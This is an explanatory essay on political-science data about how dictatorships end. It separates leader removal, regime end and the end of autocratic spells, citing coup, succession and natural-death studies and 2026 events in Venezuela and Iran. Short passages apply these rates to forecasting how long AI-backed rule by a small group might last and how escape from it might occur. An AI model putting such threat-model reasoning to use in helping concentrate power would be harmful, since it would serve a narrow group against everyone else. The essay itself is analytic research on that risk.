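# Removing a Leader and Ending a Regime: What Authoritarian Breakdown Data Imply for AI-Backed Rule

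## Leaders, ruling groups and regimes

Political scientists use the term "authoritarian breakdown" for the ways dictatorships end. A dictatorship, or autocracy, is a government whose leaders did not come to power through fair and reasonably competitive elections. Such a government can survive the loss of its leader, and it can fall without democracy replacing it. Researchers therefore record the loss of a leader, the end of a regime and the end of dictatorship as separate events, each with its own causes and frequency. The distinction also matters when asking how long a small group could hold power if it ruled through AI systems, because the history of dictators ousted by their own associates is an obvious source of evidence.

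A regime can survive the removal of its leader. In 1981 Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, hoping to end the secular regime he led. Hosni Mubarak, an officer and ruling-party official from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the same people went on governing by the same basic rules. Mubarak stayed in power until 11 February 2011, when popular demonstrations forced him to resign, according to the Center for Systemic Peace, an organisation that scores countries on how democratic they are.

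Mass protests overthrew Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, in 1979. Muslim clerics took power, arrested most of the Shah's senior men still in the country, and set up a theocracy that was as much a dictatorship as the monarchy had been.

Zine Ben Ali, the dictator of Tunisia, fled abroad in January 2011 after weeks of protests. Military and civilian figures who had until then supported him cooperated to move the country towards democracy.

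Geddes, Wright and Frantz begin *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) with these cases. They write that when a dictator loses power, the regime survives under a new leader, or is replaced by democracy or a new autocracy. These three outcomes are not equally common. Similar protests brought down the Shah and Ben Ali, but different people held power afterwards, under different rules, so how a ruler falls does not determine what follows. Geddes and her co-authors use who holds power, and by what rules, to define the terms in their data set, which covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010.

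### Ruling group and regime

Leader removal means that the ruler loses office in any way, including assassination, coup, revolt or election, regardless of what happens to the people around him.

Those people are the ruling group, the small set of people who actually make the most important decisions and from whom leaders come. Geddes and colleagues call it the leadership group. A dictator needs its members' support to stay in office, even if he has a large say in who belongs. The group is much smaller than the ruling party, since most party members influence neither policy nor the choice of leader. Formal rules rarely fix its membership, so a constitution is a poor guide to who is in it.

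A regime is the set of basic rules, formal and informal, that determine who belongs to the ruling group and how it chooses leaders and policies. The informal rules often matter more. An unwritten requirement that the ruler come from a certain ethnic group, or from among the highest-ranking officers, can outlast several constitutions. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) uses a working definition in which a regime lasts for as long as one group holds the government without a break and keeps the same basic rules, even if the individuals in the group change. By this definition, China under the Communist Party is one regime, and so is Saudi Arabia under the Al Saud family, however many rulers each has had.

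Scholars classify governments in different ways. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, in an influential theory of political survival, compare how many people a leader needs on his side with how many have a formal say in choosing him. Geddes and colleagues look instead at whose interests the ruling group represents. The choice affects which changes of government count as the end of a regime, and under the second approach a regime can end without the country becoming any freer. If officers from one ethnic group overthrow a military government dominated by another, the new junta may be as small and as repressive as the old one. In countries where ethnicity is central to political conflict, the data set still records the end of a regime, because the ruling group now represents different interests.

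The word "insider" can mean a member of the ruling group, as Mubarak was under Sadat, who already shares in the power to decide. It can also mean someone in the state apparatus that serves the group, such as a garrison commander who has troops but no voice in policy. Both kinds of insider remove leaders.

### When a regime ends

The coding rules allow a regime to end in three ways:

- Someone other than the incumbent or his ally wins a competitive election and takes office.
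- A coup, uprising, rebellion, civil war or invasion drives the government out, and a government with different rules for choosing leaders and policies replaces it.
- The ruling group changes its own basic rules so far that leaders, or the people who set major policies, now come from a different group.

A leader's death or departure is not on the list. It may coincide with the end of a regime, as the Shah's departure did, but the coders look for a change in the rules and in the group.

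Applying this takes judgement, and Geddes and colleagues say where. When elections are held, they treat a dictatorship as continuing until they are sure it has ended. Many analysts date Ghana's return to democracy to the multiparty election of 1992, but the data set dates it to 2000, when the incumbents first lost. Cameroon is a harder case. Paul Biya succeeded Ahmadou Ahidjo peacefully, which would normally count only as a change of leader. But Biya then concentrated power in his own small southern ethnic group, at the expense of the broader coalition he had inherited, so the data set codes his government as a new regime from 1983.

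Coups were the hardest events for the coders to classify. In a reshuffling coup, one general from a military command council displaces another, the council goes on choosing leaders as before, and the regime continues. In a regime-change coup, the group from which leaders come is also replaced, so the regime ends along with the leader's rule. Sources also define "coup" differently. Geddes and colleagues use the word only for overthrows by members of the regime's own military, while Milan Svolik and Philip Roessler, two other scholars of authoritarian politics, use it for any replacement of a dictator by regime insiders. A party committee that votes out its chairman has carried out a coup under the second definition but not the first, so two counts of coups may differ even when researchers agree on what happened.

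### Autocratic spells and the example of Iran

The longest unit is the autocratic spell, an unbroken run of years without democracy. One spell may contain several regimes, and each regime may have several leaders.

Iran, for example, had one autocratic spell, two regimes and four leaders between 1925 and 2010. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded the first regime, a monarchy, and his son Mohammad Reza inherited it. Mohammad Reza made the main decisions about domestic politics, foreign policy and the oil industry with a few advisers he chose himself. After 1979, a new elite of clergy and Revolutionary Guard commanders made those decisions under a clerical Supreme Leader, first Ruhollah Khomeini and then Ali Khamenei. The rules about who could become leader stayed the same when Khamenei succeeded Khomeini. *all_gwf_periods*, a published list of the data set's cases, therefore has two entries for Iran,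 one from 1925 to 1979 and one that began in 1979 and had not ended by the close of 2010. Of the three changes of leader, only the one in 1979 ended a regime, and none ended the autocratic spell.

Some observers regard Iran under Mohammad Mossadegh, prime minister in the early 1950s, as democratic, which would split the monarchy's authoritarian rule into two spells. Geddes and colleagues disagree, arguing that the Shah could still choose governments and open or close the political system as he liked.

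Iran has lost another leader since the data set closed. American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and on 8 March the Assembly of Experts, which selects the Supreme Leader, chose his son Mojtaba, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* Under the definitions above, this was a leader removal but apparently not a regime end, because the office and the procedure for filling it survived.

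Some doubt remains because the definitions depend on who holds real power, not on titles. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported in July that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had led decision-making since the killing, and that it was unclear what power the new leader held. In an opinion article, *Iran after Khamenei*, Parchizadeh (2026) sees power moving from a balance among clerics towards a security state dominated by the Revolutionary Guards. Guard commanders already belonged to the ruling group after 1979, so giving them more power would not by itself create a new regime. If the Guards alone came to decide who could lead the country, that probably would create one, and no single day would mark the old regime's end.

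A spell can include far more turnover than Iran's. Geddes and colleagues find three regimes in Bolivia between 1964 and 1979, a period that looks like one long military dictatorship because current or former military officers governed the country. The first regime was an alliance of a populist army faction with civilian groups under General René Barrientos. A junta of top officers followed in 1969, and then, from 1971, the personal rule of Hugo Banzer, who had the backing of a right-wing army faction and two political parties.

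Democracy scores do not reliably show when a regime has ended. The Polity project rates countries on a scale from −10 to 10, and some studies treat any shift of three points or more as a break between regimes. Iran's score rose by several points after the 1979 revolution, so this method would record the revolution as a step towards democracy. The method would miss the change of regime in Uganda in 1971, when General Idi Amin overthrew President Milton Obote. Uganda's score barely moved, although power passed from a civilian party government to soldiers of different ethnic origins.

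With these terms the three opening cases separate cleanly.

| Removal | Who governed next | Did the regime end? | Did the autocratic spell end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadat, 1981 | The same ruling group, under Mubarak | No | No |
| The Shah, 1979 | A new ruling group of clerics and Guard commanders | Yes | No |
| Ben Ali, 2011 | A transition to democracy | Yes | Yes |

The Tunisian entry reflects the judgement of Geddes and colleagues in 2014. A democracy can later fail, which begins a new spell. The table leaves out some rarer endings. The data set has separate codes for countries under foreign occupation, under a provisional government preparing a transition to democracy, or with no central government. The fall of a dictatorship may therefore produce neither a democracy nor another dictatorship for a time.

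### Annual rates

Comparisons between these events usually take the form of an annual rate: the chance that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Imagine 100 dictatorships on 1 January, each with its own leader. During the year ten of the leaders lose office, so the annual rate of leader removal is 10 per cent. In four of those ten countries the regime ends as well, which makes the rate of regime end 4 per cent. In one of the four, democracy follows, and the rate at which autocratic spells end is 1 per cent. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

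Small differences between annual rates grow large over time. If an event has a constant annual rate *r*, the chance that it has not happened after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. After ten years at the rates above, about 35 of the original 100 leaders would still be in office, since 0.9^10 is roughly 0.35. About 66 of the original regimes would survive, and about 90 of the countries would never have left dictatorship.

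A published rate also depends on which cases the researchers count. When Geddes and colleagues compare leaders with regimes, they count only leaders in power on 1 January, which leaves out a ruler who seizes office in March and loses it that October. They also exclude leaders who died naturally or fell to a foreign invasion. Both choices are reasonable for a study of domestic politics, but they make the rate lower than the rate at which rulers lose office by any means.

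### AI-backed rule and escape

AI-backed rule is rule by one person or a small group whose control rests mainly on AI systems rather than on the cooperation of many people. No country has yet been ruled this way, but AI systems might do the work for which rulers now need soldiers, police and officials. A dictatorship that uses AI, for example for surveillance or censorship, does not qualify if it would collapse once the people who serve it stopped obeying.

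Escape means ending the concentration of power so that no small group can rule unchecked. Replacing one ruler or dictatorship with another does not count. By this definition, neither Egypt in 1981 nor Iran in 1979 escaped, even though Iran's revolution removed an entire ruling group. The closest historical counterpart to escape is the end of an autocratic spell, though the match is loose. The data set can record a democracy once an incumbent has lost a competitive election and the winner has taken office. Under AI-backed rule, an election might change the government without changing who controls the AI systems.

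A forecaster could estimate how long AI-backed rule might last by using the annual rate at which insiders removed past dictators as the yearly chance that such rule ends. The estimate depends on which event the forecaster counts: a ruler's loss of office, the end of his regime, or the end of the autocratic spell. In the invented example, this choice changes the rate from 10 per cent a year to 1 per cent. Neither figure accounts for any effect AI might have on the three events.

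## How often removing a dictator ends the regime

Geddes and colleagues find that only about 45 per cent of leader changes in dictatorships since the Second World War ended the regime. Their data set covers 280 regimes in countries with more than one million people and contains 4,587 observations, each for one country in one year.

When a regime did end, another autocracy replaced it more than half the time. Out of 100 changes of leader, then, about 55 left the same regime in power, roughly 23 or more brought a new dictatorship, and 22 or fewer led to democracy.

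Democracy has followed the fall of authoritarian regimes more often since the Cold War. Among regimes that broke down between 1990 and 2010, democracy replaced about two in three dominant-party regimes and about half of those built around one man. The average since 1946 therefore understates how often this has happened in recent decades.

The chance of democracy also varies with how the regime falls. Geddes and colleagues separate regimes that ended by force, through a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion, from those that ended through an election or a change of rules by insiders. Fewer than one in five of the forced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of the others. Insiders can cause either kind of ending, by overthrowing a government or by negotiating its end. Geddes and colleagues caution that they did not control for other differences between the countries,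 so force may not be what makes democracy less likely.

Some dictators have good reason to stay in power until someone forces them out. After losing office, 69 per cent of rulers who had governed without a strong party or junta faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of dominant-party regimes. For most types of dictatorship, the danger was greater when the regime fell too, because the ruler's enemies, rather than his former allies, then decided what happened to him.

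### Yearly rates for leaders and regimes

The 45 per cent share describes what happened after a leader left office. To measure how often leaders and regimes fall, Geddes and colleagues compared annual rates. They took the dates leaders entered and left office from two existing data sets, Archigos and one compiled by Svolik, and excluded natural deaths and foreign invasions. They also repeated the calculation without leaders who faced term limits, because leaving office can be routine for them.

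They sorted dictatorships by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces.

| Type of regime | Who is in control | Leaders ousted per year | Regimes ending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | A royal family | About 5% | About 2% |
| Dominant-party | A ruling party | A little higher than in monarchies | Lower than for leaders, by a wider margin than in monarchies |
| Military | Officers who constrain one another | About 16% to 20%, depending on the data | About 13% |
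| Personalist | One man and a narrow group around him | Close to the regime rate | Close to the leader rate |

In every type of dictatorship, leaders fall more often than regimes end. The size of the gap seems to depend on whether anyone besides the ruler can choose a successor. A royal family can replace a king and keep the throne. A ruling party can replace a president and stay in power, and may do so on a schedule. In Mexico, General Manuel Ávila Camacho chose Miguel Alemán, a civilian lawyer from the same party, to succeed him as president, and the party continued to rule.

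A personalist ruler has usually weakened any body that could manage a succession. Jean-Claude Duvalier did succeed his father François in Haiti, but such successions are rarer in personalist dictatorships than elsewhere. The definitions may also explain part of the result. If a regime's basic rules amount to one man's discretion, his fall is more likely to change who belongs to the ruling group. But if his successor comes from the same inner circle, the coders record only a change of leader, not the end of the regime.

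The monarchy figures are based on few cases. Twelve monarchies collapsed during the period, and seven were still in power when Geddes and colleagues wrote. Excluding natural deaths also affects the figures for monarchies more than those for other regimes, since kings often die on the throne. Counting those successions would raise the rate at which monarchs change but barely affect the rate at which monarchies end.

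Military regimes have high rates in both columns. Leaders nearly always lose office when their regime ends, so dividing the regime rate by the leader rate shows roughly how often a leader's loss of office coincides with the end of the regime. The share is about 40 per cent in monarchies and between 65 and 80 per cent in military regimes. The military figure is surprising because military governments are known for generals who overthrow one another while the army goes on ruling.

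### Why military regimes end so often

Kim and Kroeger, in *Regime and Leader Instability Under Two Forms of Military Rule*, distinguish collegial military rule, in which officers govern as a group, from personalist military rule, in which one strongman dominates. They found that only collegial rule was unusually unstable. Its leaders were more likely than other autocrats to lose office, whether by regular procedures or by force, and its regimes were more likely to end.

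Collegial military regimes and their leaders tended to fall in different ways, however. The regimes were fragile because they were more likely than other autocracies to democratise, but they were no more likely to give way to a new dictatorship. When their leaders lost office irregularly, the cause was usually a reshuffling coup, which replaced the leader but left the regime in place.

These findings fit the yearly rates, because the 13 per cent of military regimes that end each year include many that hand power to elected civilians, which also removes the leader. Geddes and colleagues find that military dictatorships, unlike the other types, end without coercion more often than with it. So the closeness of the two rates doesn't show that coups against military rulers usually end the regime.

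Kim and Kroeger take their results as strong support for theories that stress officers' desire to keep the armed forces united. According to these theories, if governing threatens to split the army, officers may prefer giving up power to fighting each other for it, partly because they can return to barracks with their careers intact. A strongman who has sidelined his fellow officers has no comparable position to return to.

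Much of this depends on who counts as a military ruler. Idi Amin was a general, but Geddes and colleagues classify his government in Uganda as personalist because he excluded most of the military from decisions. In a rival data set, José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland classify any dictator who has ever been an officer as military. Their data set mixes strongmen with juntas and contains more than twice as many years of military rule.

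In "Why Dictatorships Fall," a chapter of their later book, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) report that military-led regimes don't last as long as civilian ones. Concentrating power in one man's hands makes military-led regimes more durable but shortens the life of party-led regimes. So how closely a regime is tied to its ruler does not by itself determine how long it will survive.

### How long leaders, regimes and spells last

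The difference in rates corresponds to a difference in duration. In the Archigos data, dictators stay in office for about seven years on average. Geddes and colleagues find that regimes last about twice as long on average, with a median of 14 years. They calculate a median of 28 years for autocratic spells, using scores from the Polity project to decide when a country has become democratic.

Treating each leader's fall as the end of a regime therefore underestimates how long regimes last by about 50 per cent, while recording an end only when a country becomes democratic overestimates it by about 100 per cent.

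The size of the second error varies by regime type. Dominant-party regimes and monarchies tend to last about as long as the spells in Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland's data. The median military or personalist regime lasts eight years, while the median spell in those data lasts 23. Countries with military or personalist regimes often pass through several dictatorships before they reach democracy, if they reach it at all.

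An average also describes individual rulers poorly. In Svolik's data on leaders who served between 1946 and 2008, which McGovern (2016) describes in *Dictators Who Dominate*, the mean time in office was 7.2 years but the median was three and a half. Leaving out those who fell within a year raises the median to six years. About one in ten lasted 20 years or longer, which pulls up the mean. A single annual rate for all dictators combines newcomers who may not survive the year with established rulers whom almost nobody can remove.

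### Who removes dictators

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and then lost it by nonconstitutional means. He wanted to isolate the cases in which leaders most plausibly left against their will, so he excluded natural deaths and exits through a constitutional process, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession.

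He could establish how 303 of them lost power:

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts all 205 removals by insiders as coups, using the term broadly. His insiders include members of the dictator's inner circle, the government and the repressive apparatus, so some shared power while others only served those who held it. Removals by insiders remain the largest category even without the leaders who lasted less than a year.

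The count is good evidence against the popular image of a dictator brought down by crowds in the capital. Svolik concludes that the main political conflict in dictatorships is among insiders. But the 68 per cent figure covers only irregular exits. It is also not an annual rate, because it doesn't account for how long the leaders were in power.

Svolik's 68 per cent figure also doesn't measure what happened to the regime, and he did not design it for forecasts about regimes. The 205 cases include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the coup in which army officers overthrew Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, in 1966. The Communist Party went on ruling the Soviet Union after Khrushchev, whereas in Ghana soldiers replaced a civilian party government.

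Svolik also explains why insiders threaten some dictators far more than others. Most dictators are what he calls contested autocrats, who depend on allies strong enough to overthrow them. The allies' threat to rebel is the only effective check on a ruler who tries to take more than his share of power. But because a rebellion may fail, allies sometimes tolerate a small power grab. A ruler who gets away with several may become an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer credibly threaten. When such a ruler leaves office, the cause usually lies outside his inner circle. Svolik's examples are Saddam Hussein, whom a foreign occupier removed, Muammar Gaddafi, who fell to an uprising, and Joseph Stalin, who died of a stroke.

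### When a dictator dies in office

Natural deaths are absent from both the yearly rates and Svolik's count, yet they offer a useful comparison, because the leader disappears without anyone having moved against him. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, argue that most leadership transitions create opportunities for regime change but that death in office does not. They studied all 79 autocratic leaders who died naturally in office between 1946 and 2012, and summarised the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

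| | Natural death in office | Other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| If the regime had fallen by the following year: new autocracy | 70% | 54% |
| If the regime had fallen by the following year: democracy | 30% | 46% |

Together, the rows imply that democracy had arrived by the following year after about 4 per cent of natural deaths and about 26 per cent of the other exits. The first figure rests on very few cases, since only about ten of the 79 deaths led to the fall of the regime within that time.

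Uzbekistan provided an example while the study was in press. President Islam Karimov, who had ruled since independence in 1991, died in September 2016. Under the constitution, power should have passed to the chairman of the Senate. The elite ignored this rule and gave power to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and two months later the regime was still intact.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the pattern to the incentives of the people around the dictator. A dictator who dies in office has kept their support, or at least has not driven them to overthrow him. They owe their positions to the existing order and could lose everything in a quarrel over the succession, so they tend to unite behind a new leader. A coup or a mass protest, by contrast, is a sign that important people had already turned against the dictator.

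We therefore cannot attribute the gap between 87 and 43 per cent to how the leaders left office, because those who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the rest. A regime that has lasted that long under one man has already proved hard to bring down. If officers had shot Karimov in 2016, the outcome might have been quite different.

The 43 per cent figure covers more than removals by insiders. According to the university's announcement of the study, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the comparison group also includes civil wars, foreign interventions, popular revolts and leaders who reached their term limits. Some of these events are far more likely than a palace coup to remove a whole ruling group. Estimating how often regimes survive an insider coup requires data that classify the coups themselves.

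Personalist regimes can survive the natural death of their leader, even though leader and regime fall at nearly the same yearly rate in those dictatorships. Good Authority reports that 22 per cent of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed after such a death, compared with 6 per cent of dictatorships with stronger institutions. Geddes and colleagues write in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that the death of a dictator who has concentrated great power is especially likely to cause a crisis for the regime. The figures are compatible with this because collapse was several times more likely in highly personalised dictatorships, though most survived.

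A personalist regime usually survives when its ruler dies with his supporters still loyal, but it is much less likely to survive when someone forces him out. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also found that instability after a ruler's death is more likely where there is no strong party or where there have been recent coups or protests.

### Dictators who have ruled for decades

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's later study, *After Putin* (2022), examines both how authoritarian leaders left office and what followed. It covers 123 authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, and the 181 leaders who governed them between 1992 and 2019. It focuses on rulers who, like Vladimir Putin, had been in power for at least 20 years.

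Natural death was the most common exit for these long-serving leaders, at 31 per cent. Revolts removed 24 per cent, and coups only 10 per cent. Among personalist rulers with 20 years in office, 40 per cent died in office, and coups were even rarer. This matches Svolik's argument that rulers who survive long enough can become too secure for their allies to remove. His 68 per cent figure would therefore be a misleading forecast for an established dictator, even allowing for its exclusion of natural deaths.

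When a leader left office after 20 years or more, the same regime was still in power the following year in 45 per cent of cases. A new autocracy had emerged in 31 per cent and a democracy in 24 per cent. The results were much the same after five years.

The share that became democracies fell to 20 per cent for personalist leaders with such long tenures, and to 8 per cent for those who were also at least 65 when they left. Each narrower group includes fewer leaders, so the last figure deserves the least weight. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that long-serving rulers stay in power by weakening institutions and civil society and pushing aside competent officials, which leaves their successors little to build a democracy on.

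In the three decades after the Cold War, democracy often followed the removal of a dictator who had served less than 20 years. This happened in 48 per cent of cases, about twice the rate that Geddes and colleagues found for all leadership changes since 1946. The two samples differ in more than their dates, because the later one has no monarchies and the 48 per cent figure excludes the longest-serving rulers.

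These numbers also depend on identifying the right person as leader. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz record whoever actually holds power, whatever his title, so they treat Putin as Russia's leader throughout Dmitry Medvedev's presidency from 2008 to 2012. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019, but kept great influence as chairman of the Security Council. Tokayev forced him out of that post in January 2022, amid large protests, and arrested powerful figures linked to him. Kazakhstan's change of leader therefore counts as a peaceful handover in 2019 if leaders are identified by title, but as a removal by an insider in 2022 if they are identified by actual power.

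### Leaders removed from outside in 2026

Foreign powers removed the leaders of two authoritarian governments in early 2026. American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January and took him to the United States to face trial. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within days. In Iran, American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

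Neither event was an insider coup. Svolik would group them with the 16 leaders removed by foreign intervention, and his yearly rates for leaders exclude such cases because they concern domestic politics. Including them in a count of dictators ousted by their associates would inflate that count.

They also differ from the foreign interventions that most clearly ended regimes. Geddes and colleagues list three regime collapses caused by foreign occupation: the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. An occupying army can dismantle a ruling group and decide who may replace it. In Caracas and Tehran, the attackers removed the leader, and the immediate successor came from inside the regime.

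In Venezuela, the vice-president's promotion changed the leader but did not by itself end the regime. A foreign government's influence over the new leadership makes it harder to tell whether the ruling group has changed. It is also hard to tell in Iran, where the new Supreme Leader's real power was still unclear in July.

Venezuela had already been through a more common kind of succession when Hugo Chávez died in office in 2013. Maduro took over, and the regime continued. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cited unrest under Maduro as a sign that the successors of personalist rulers are often less skilled at establishing control, though they warned that they had few cases. Their study of deaths in office first measured regime survival at one year, and by early October 2026 neither Venezuela nor Iran had reached that point.

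## Coups that replace the leader and coups that end the regime

Of 78 successful coups against dictatorships between 1970 and 2006, 40 (51 per cent) replaced the leader while the regime continued, and 38 ended the regime as well. The count comes from Aksoy, Carter and Wright's *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, whose data appendix lists every case.

The balance varies by decade. The list has 22 reshuffling and 16 regime-change coups in the 1970s, 12 and 15 in the 1980s, and 6 and 7 from 1990 to 2006. The counts for the last period are too small to establish a trend. Bolivia, Burkina Faso and Mauritania account for 14 of the 78 coups, so the cases are not fully independent.

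Aksoy and colleagues define a coup more narrowly than Svolik does. At least one of the people carrying it out must be serving in the military or security forces, and they must move troops or publicly announce that the leader has fallen. They must also target the person who actually rules. The fall of Najibullah's government in Afghanistan in 1992 does not count as a coup by this definition, because the leader of the group that overthrew it had already broken with the regime.

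Svolik's broader count also includes leaders whom a ruling party removed without help from soldiers. The party usually stays in power afterward, so regimes would probably survive more often in his cases.

*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021) introduced Colpus, a global data set that applies the same distinction to coups since the Second World War. It classifies each coup by whether the plotters sought to preserve the ruling coalition or to alter it significantly. Classifying by aims allows failed attempts, about half of the total, to be included. But a coup's result can differ from its aim, since officers who only want a new president may set off the collapse of the whole regime.

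Chin and colleagues also found that poverty, long known to predict coups, predicts only regime-change coups. If so, reshuffling coups should make up a larger share of all coups in richer countries, and the 51 per cent figure may not apply there, because most countries on the list are poor.

### The decision rule

To tell the two types of successful coup apart, Aksoy and colleagues rely on the regime dates in the data set by Geddes and colleagues. The combined procedure runs roughly as follows:

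1. Confirm that the event meets the definition of a coup and that the ruler lost power during it.
2. Confirm that the country was a dictatorship at the time.
3. Identify the successor's group. If he came from the ousted ruler's inner circle, only the leader has changed.
4. If the ruling group changed along with the leader, record the end of the regime. The arrival of officers from a different ethnic group can be enough.
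5. If the new leader promised elections, check who held power in the meantime. When one officer replaces another and the regime doesn't collapse, the coup is a reshuffle despite the promise. When the coup also transfers power to civilians, the regime has ended.

The fifth step reflects what observers can know at the time. A general who promises elections may postpone them for years or never hold them, so his promise alone doesn't change who rules.

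Failed coups are harder to classify because the coders have to imagine what would have happened if the coup had succeeded. Aksoy and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are partly subjective, and they give a reason for each one. Their guidelines show what they count as a new ruling group.

| What the plotters apparently intended, or who they were | Usual classification |
|---|---|
| Officers who wanted to restore the military's influence over the ruler | Reshuffling |
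| Officers who wanted to keep new groups out of the government, for example after a peace agreement | Reshuffling, unless they would also have excluded the ruler's ethnic group |
| Officers from an ethnic group with little or no share in power | Regime change, unless the ruler came from the same group or ethnicity played no part |
| Officers who would have ruled without the leader's family, where power had already passed from father to son | Regime change |
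| Officers who attacked a monarchy without allies in the royal family | Regime change |
| Junior officers who attacked a civilian ruler | Regime change |
| Officers who planned elections open to independent opposition parties | Regime change |

The last row does not quite match the rule for successful coups. Plans for open elections count towards regime change if the coup fails, but if an officer overthrows another officer and promises open elections, the coup counts only as a reshuffle. The shares of the two types among failed and successful coups are therefore not strictly comparable.

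In 1970, Colonel Octave Cayard used three Coast Guard ships to shell the palace of Haiti's president, François Duvalier, then sailed to the American base at Guantánamo when no wider rebellion followed. The coders classified this failed coup as an attempted regime change because Duvalier had sidelined Cayard's branch of the military, and they assumed that a government led by Cayard would have excluded the Duvalier family.

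### Hard cases

In Tunisia in 1987, Prime Minister Zine Ben Ali removed President Habib Bourguiba after doctors declared the 84-year-old unfit to govern. Ben Ali came from the inner circle and the ruling party stayed in power, so the event is easy to class as a reshuffle. The regime lasted until Ben Ali fell in 2011. It is less clear whether the event was a coup at all, because Ben Ali was a career general in a civilian post, and under the coding rules a cabinet seat does not by itself make someone a member of the military.

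Guatemala's 1983 coup tests the rule on elections. General Óscar Mejía Víctores, the defence minister, overthrew General Efraín Ríos Montt, who had taken power in a coup the year before. Mejía Víctores later held elections, and a civilian won the presidency. Aksoy and colleagues nevertheless list the coup as a reshuffle, because one general replaced another and the army continued to govern after the coup.

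Burkina Faso had three coups in five years. Junior officers and non-commissioned officers led by Jean-Baptiste Ouédraogo overthrew Saye Zerbo in 1982. Thomas Sankara ousted Ouédraogo in 1983, and Blaise Compaoré led the 1987 coup in which Sankara died, according to the Center for Systemic Peace. Aksoy and colleagues list the 1982 and 1987 coups as regime changes but the 1983 coup as a reshuffle.

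The classification of the 1987 coup is debatable. Good Authority's *Burkina Faso leading a wave or joining the club* reports that Compaoré had helped bring Sankara to power four years earlier. The coup therefore replaced one member of a group with another, if judged by the inner-circle test alone. The coders may have concluded that Compaoré brought in a different group and different rules, but the appendix gives no reasons for how successful coups were classified.

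In Burma in 1988, senior insiders ended a regime. General Saw Maung, the head of the armed forces, seized power in September during mass protests. His junta ended the rule of the party through which Ne Win had governed since the 1960s, so the coders list the coup as a regime change. Burma remained a dictatorship under men who had served the old one. Although Ne Win had given up the party leadership in July, the appendix names him as the leader who fell, which means the coders thought he had kept real power until the coup.

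President Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo died of natural causes in 2005, and the army installed his son instead of the constitutional successor. Togo's entry for that year is therefore not a removal in the ordinary sense. Something similar happened in Chad in 2021, after President Idriss Déby died fighting rebels. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (2023), a history based on updated Colpus data, describes how officers suspended the constitution and installed Déby's son Mahamat, a general, to prop up the regime. They passed over the president of the national assembly, who was next in line.

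In both countries, the army broke the rules of succession to keep the ruling group in power. Such cases may appear on a list of successful coups, but they don't belong in a count of dictators ousted by their associates.

Whether Mali's leader changed in May 2021 depends on who counts as the leader. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* counts the removal of the interim president, Bah Ndaw, as a successful coup, but it also reports that the junta behind him already held real power. Assimi Goïta, the vice-president who ousted Ndaw, led that junta. Aksoy and colleagues don't count a coup when the target is only a nominal head of government, so a coder following their rule could decide that Mali's ruler had not changed.

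These disputes have little effect on the reshuffling share, because each reclassified case shifts it by 1.3 percentage points. If Burkina Faso in 1987 and Burma in 1988 both counted as reshuffles, the share would rise from 51 to 54 per cent.

### What is true by definition

When members of the inner circle replace the leader and keep the rules, the regime survives by definition. Since the coders put the 40 reshuffling coups on the list because the regime survived, citing them as proof that coups by insiders preserve regimes would be circular. The data do show that such coups made up about half of all successful coups against dictatorships in the period.

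Insiders can also end a regime. The list includes only coups that involved at least one serving member of the military or security forces, so people inside the state apparatus helped to end all 38 regimes. Some regime-change coups were led by people even closer to the ruler. Mohammad Daoud, who abolished Afghanistan's monarchy in 1973, was a cousin of the king he overthrew. In Portugal in 1974, army officers brought down a dictatorship that had lasted for decades, and democracy followed.

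Predicting a coup's effect requires something observable beforehand, such as the rank of the officers who lead it. Coups led by the most senior officers are more likely to succeed than those led by middle or lower ranks, and they tend to sustain authoritarian rule. Successful coups led by lower-ranking officers are more likely to end the regime. The 51 per cent figure includes both kinds of coup, so it probably understates how often a regime survives when its most senior members remove the leader.

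### A lower threshold for regime change

The even split also depends on how much the rules must change before a regime counts as new. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) define regimes much as Geddes and colleagues do, but they count smaller changes as the end of a regime. Their Historical Regimes Data record more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and other political units, in some cases going back to 1789.

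For the countries and years that both data sets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods, or 487 in all. Djuve and colleagues count 925, almost twice as many. Part of the difference arises because Djuve and colleagues record short transitional governments as separate regimes, to avoid overstating how long the others lasted.

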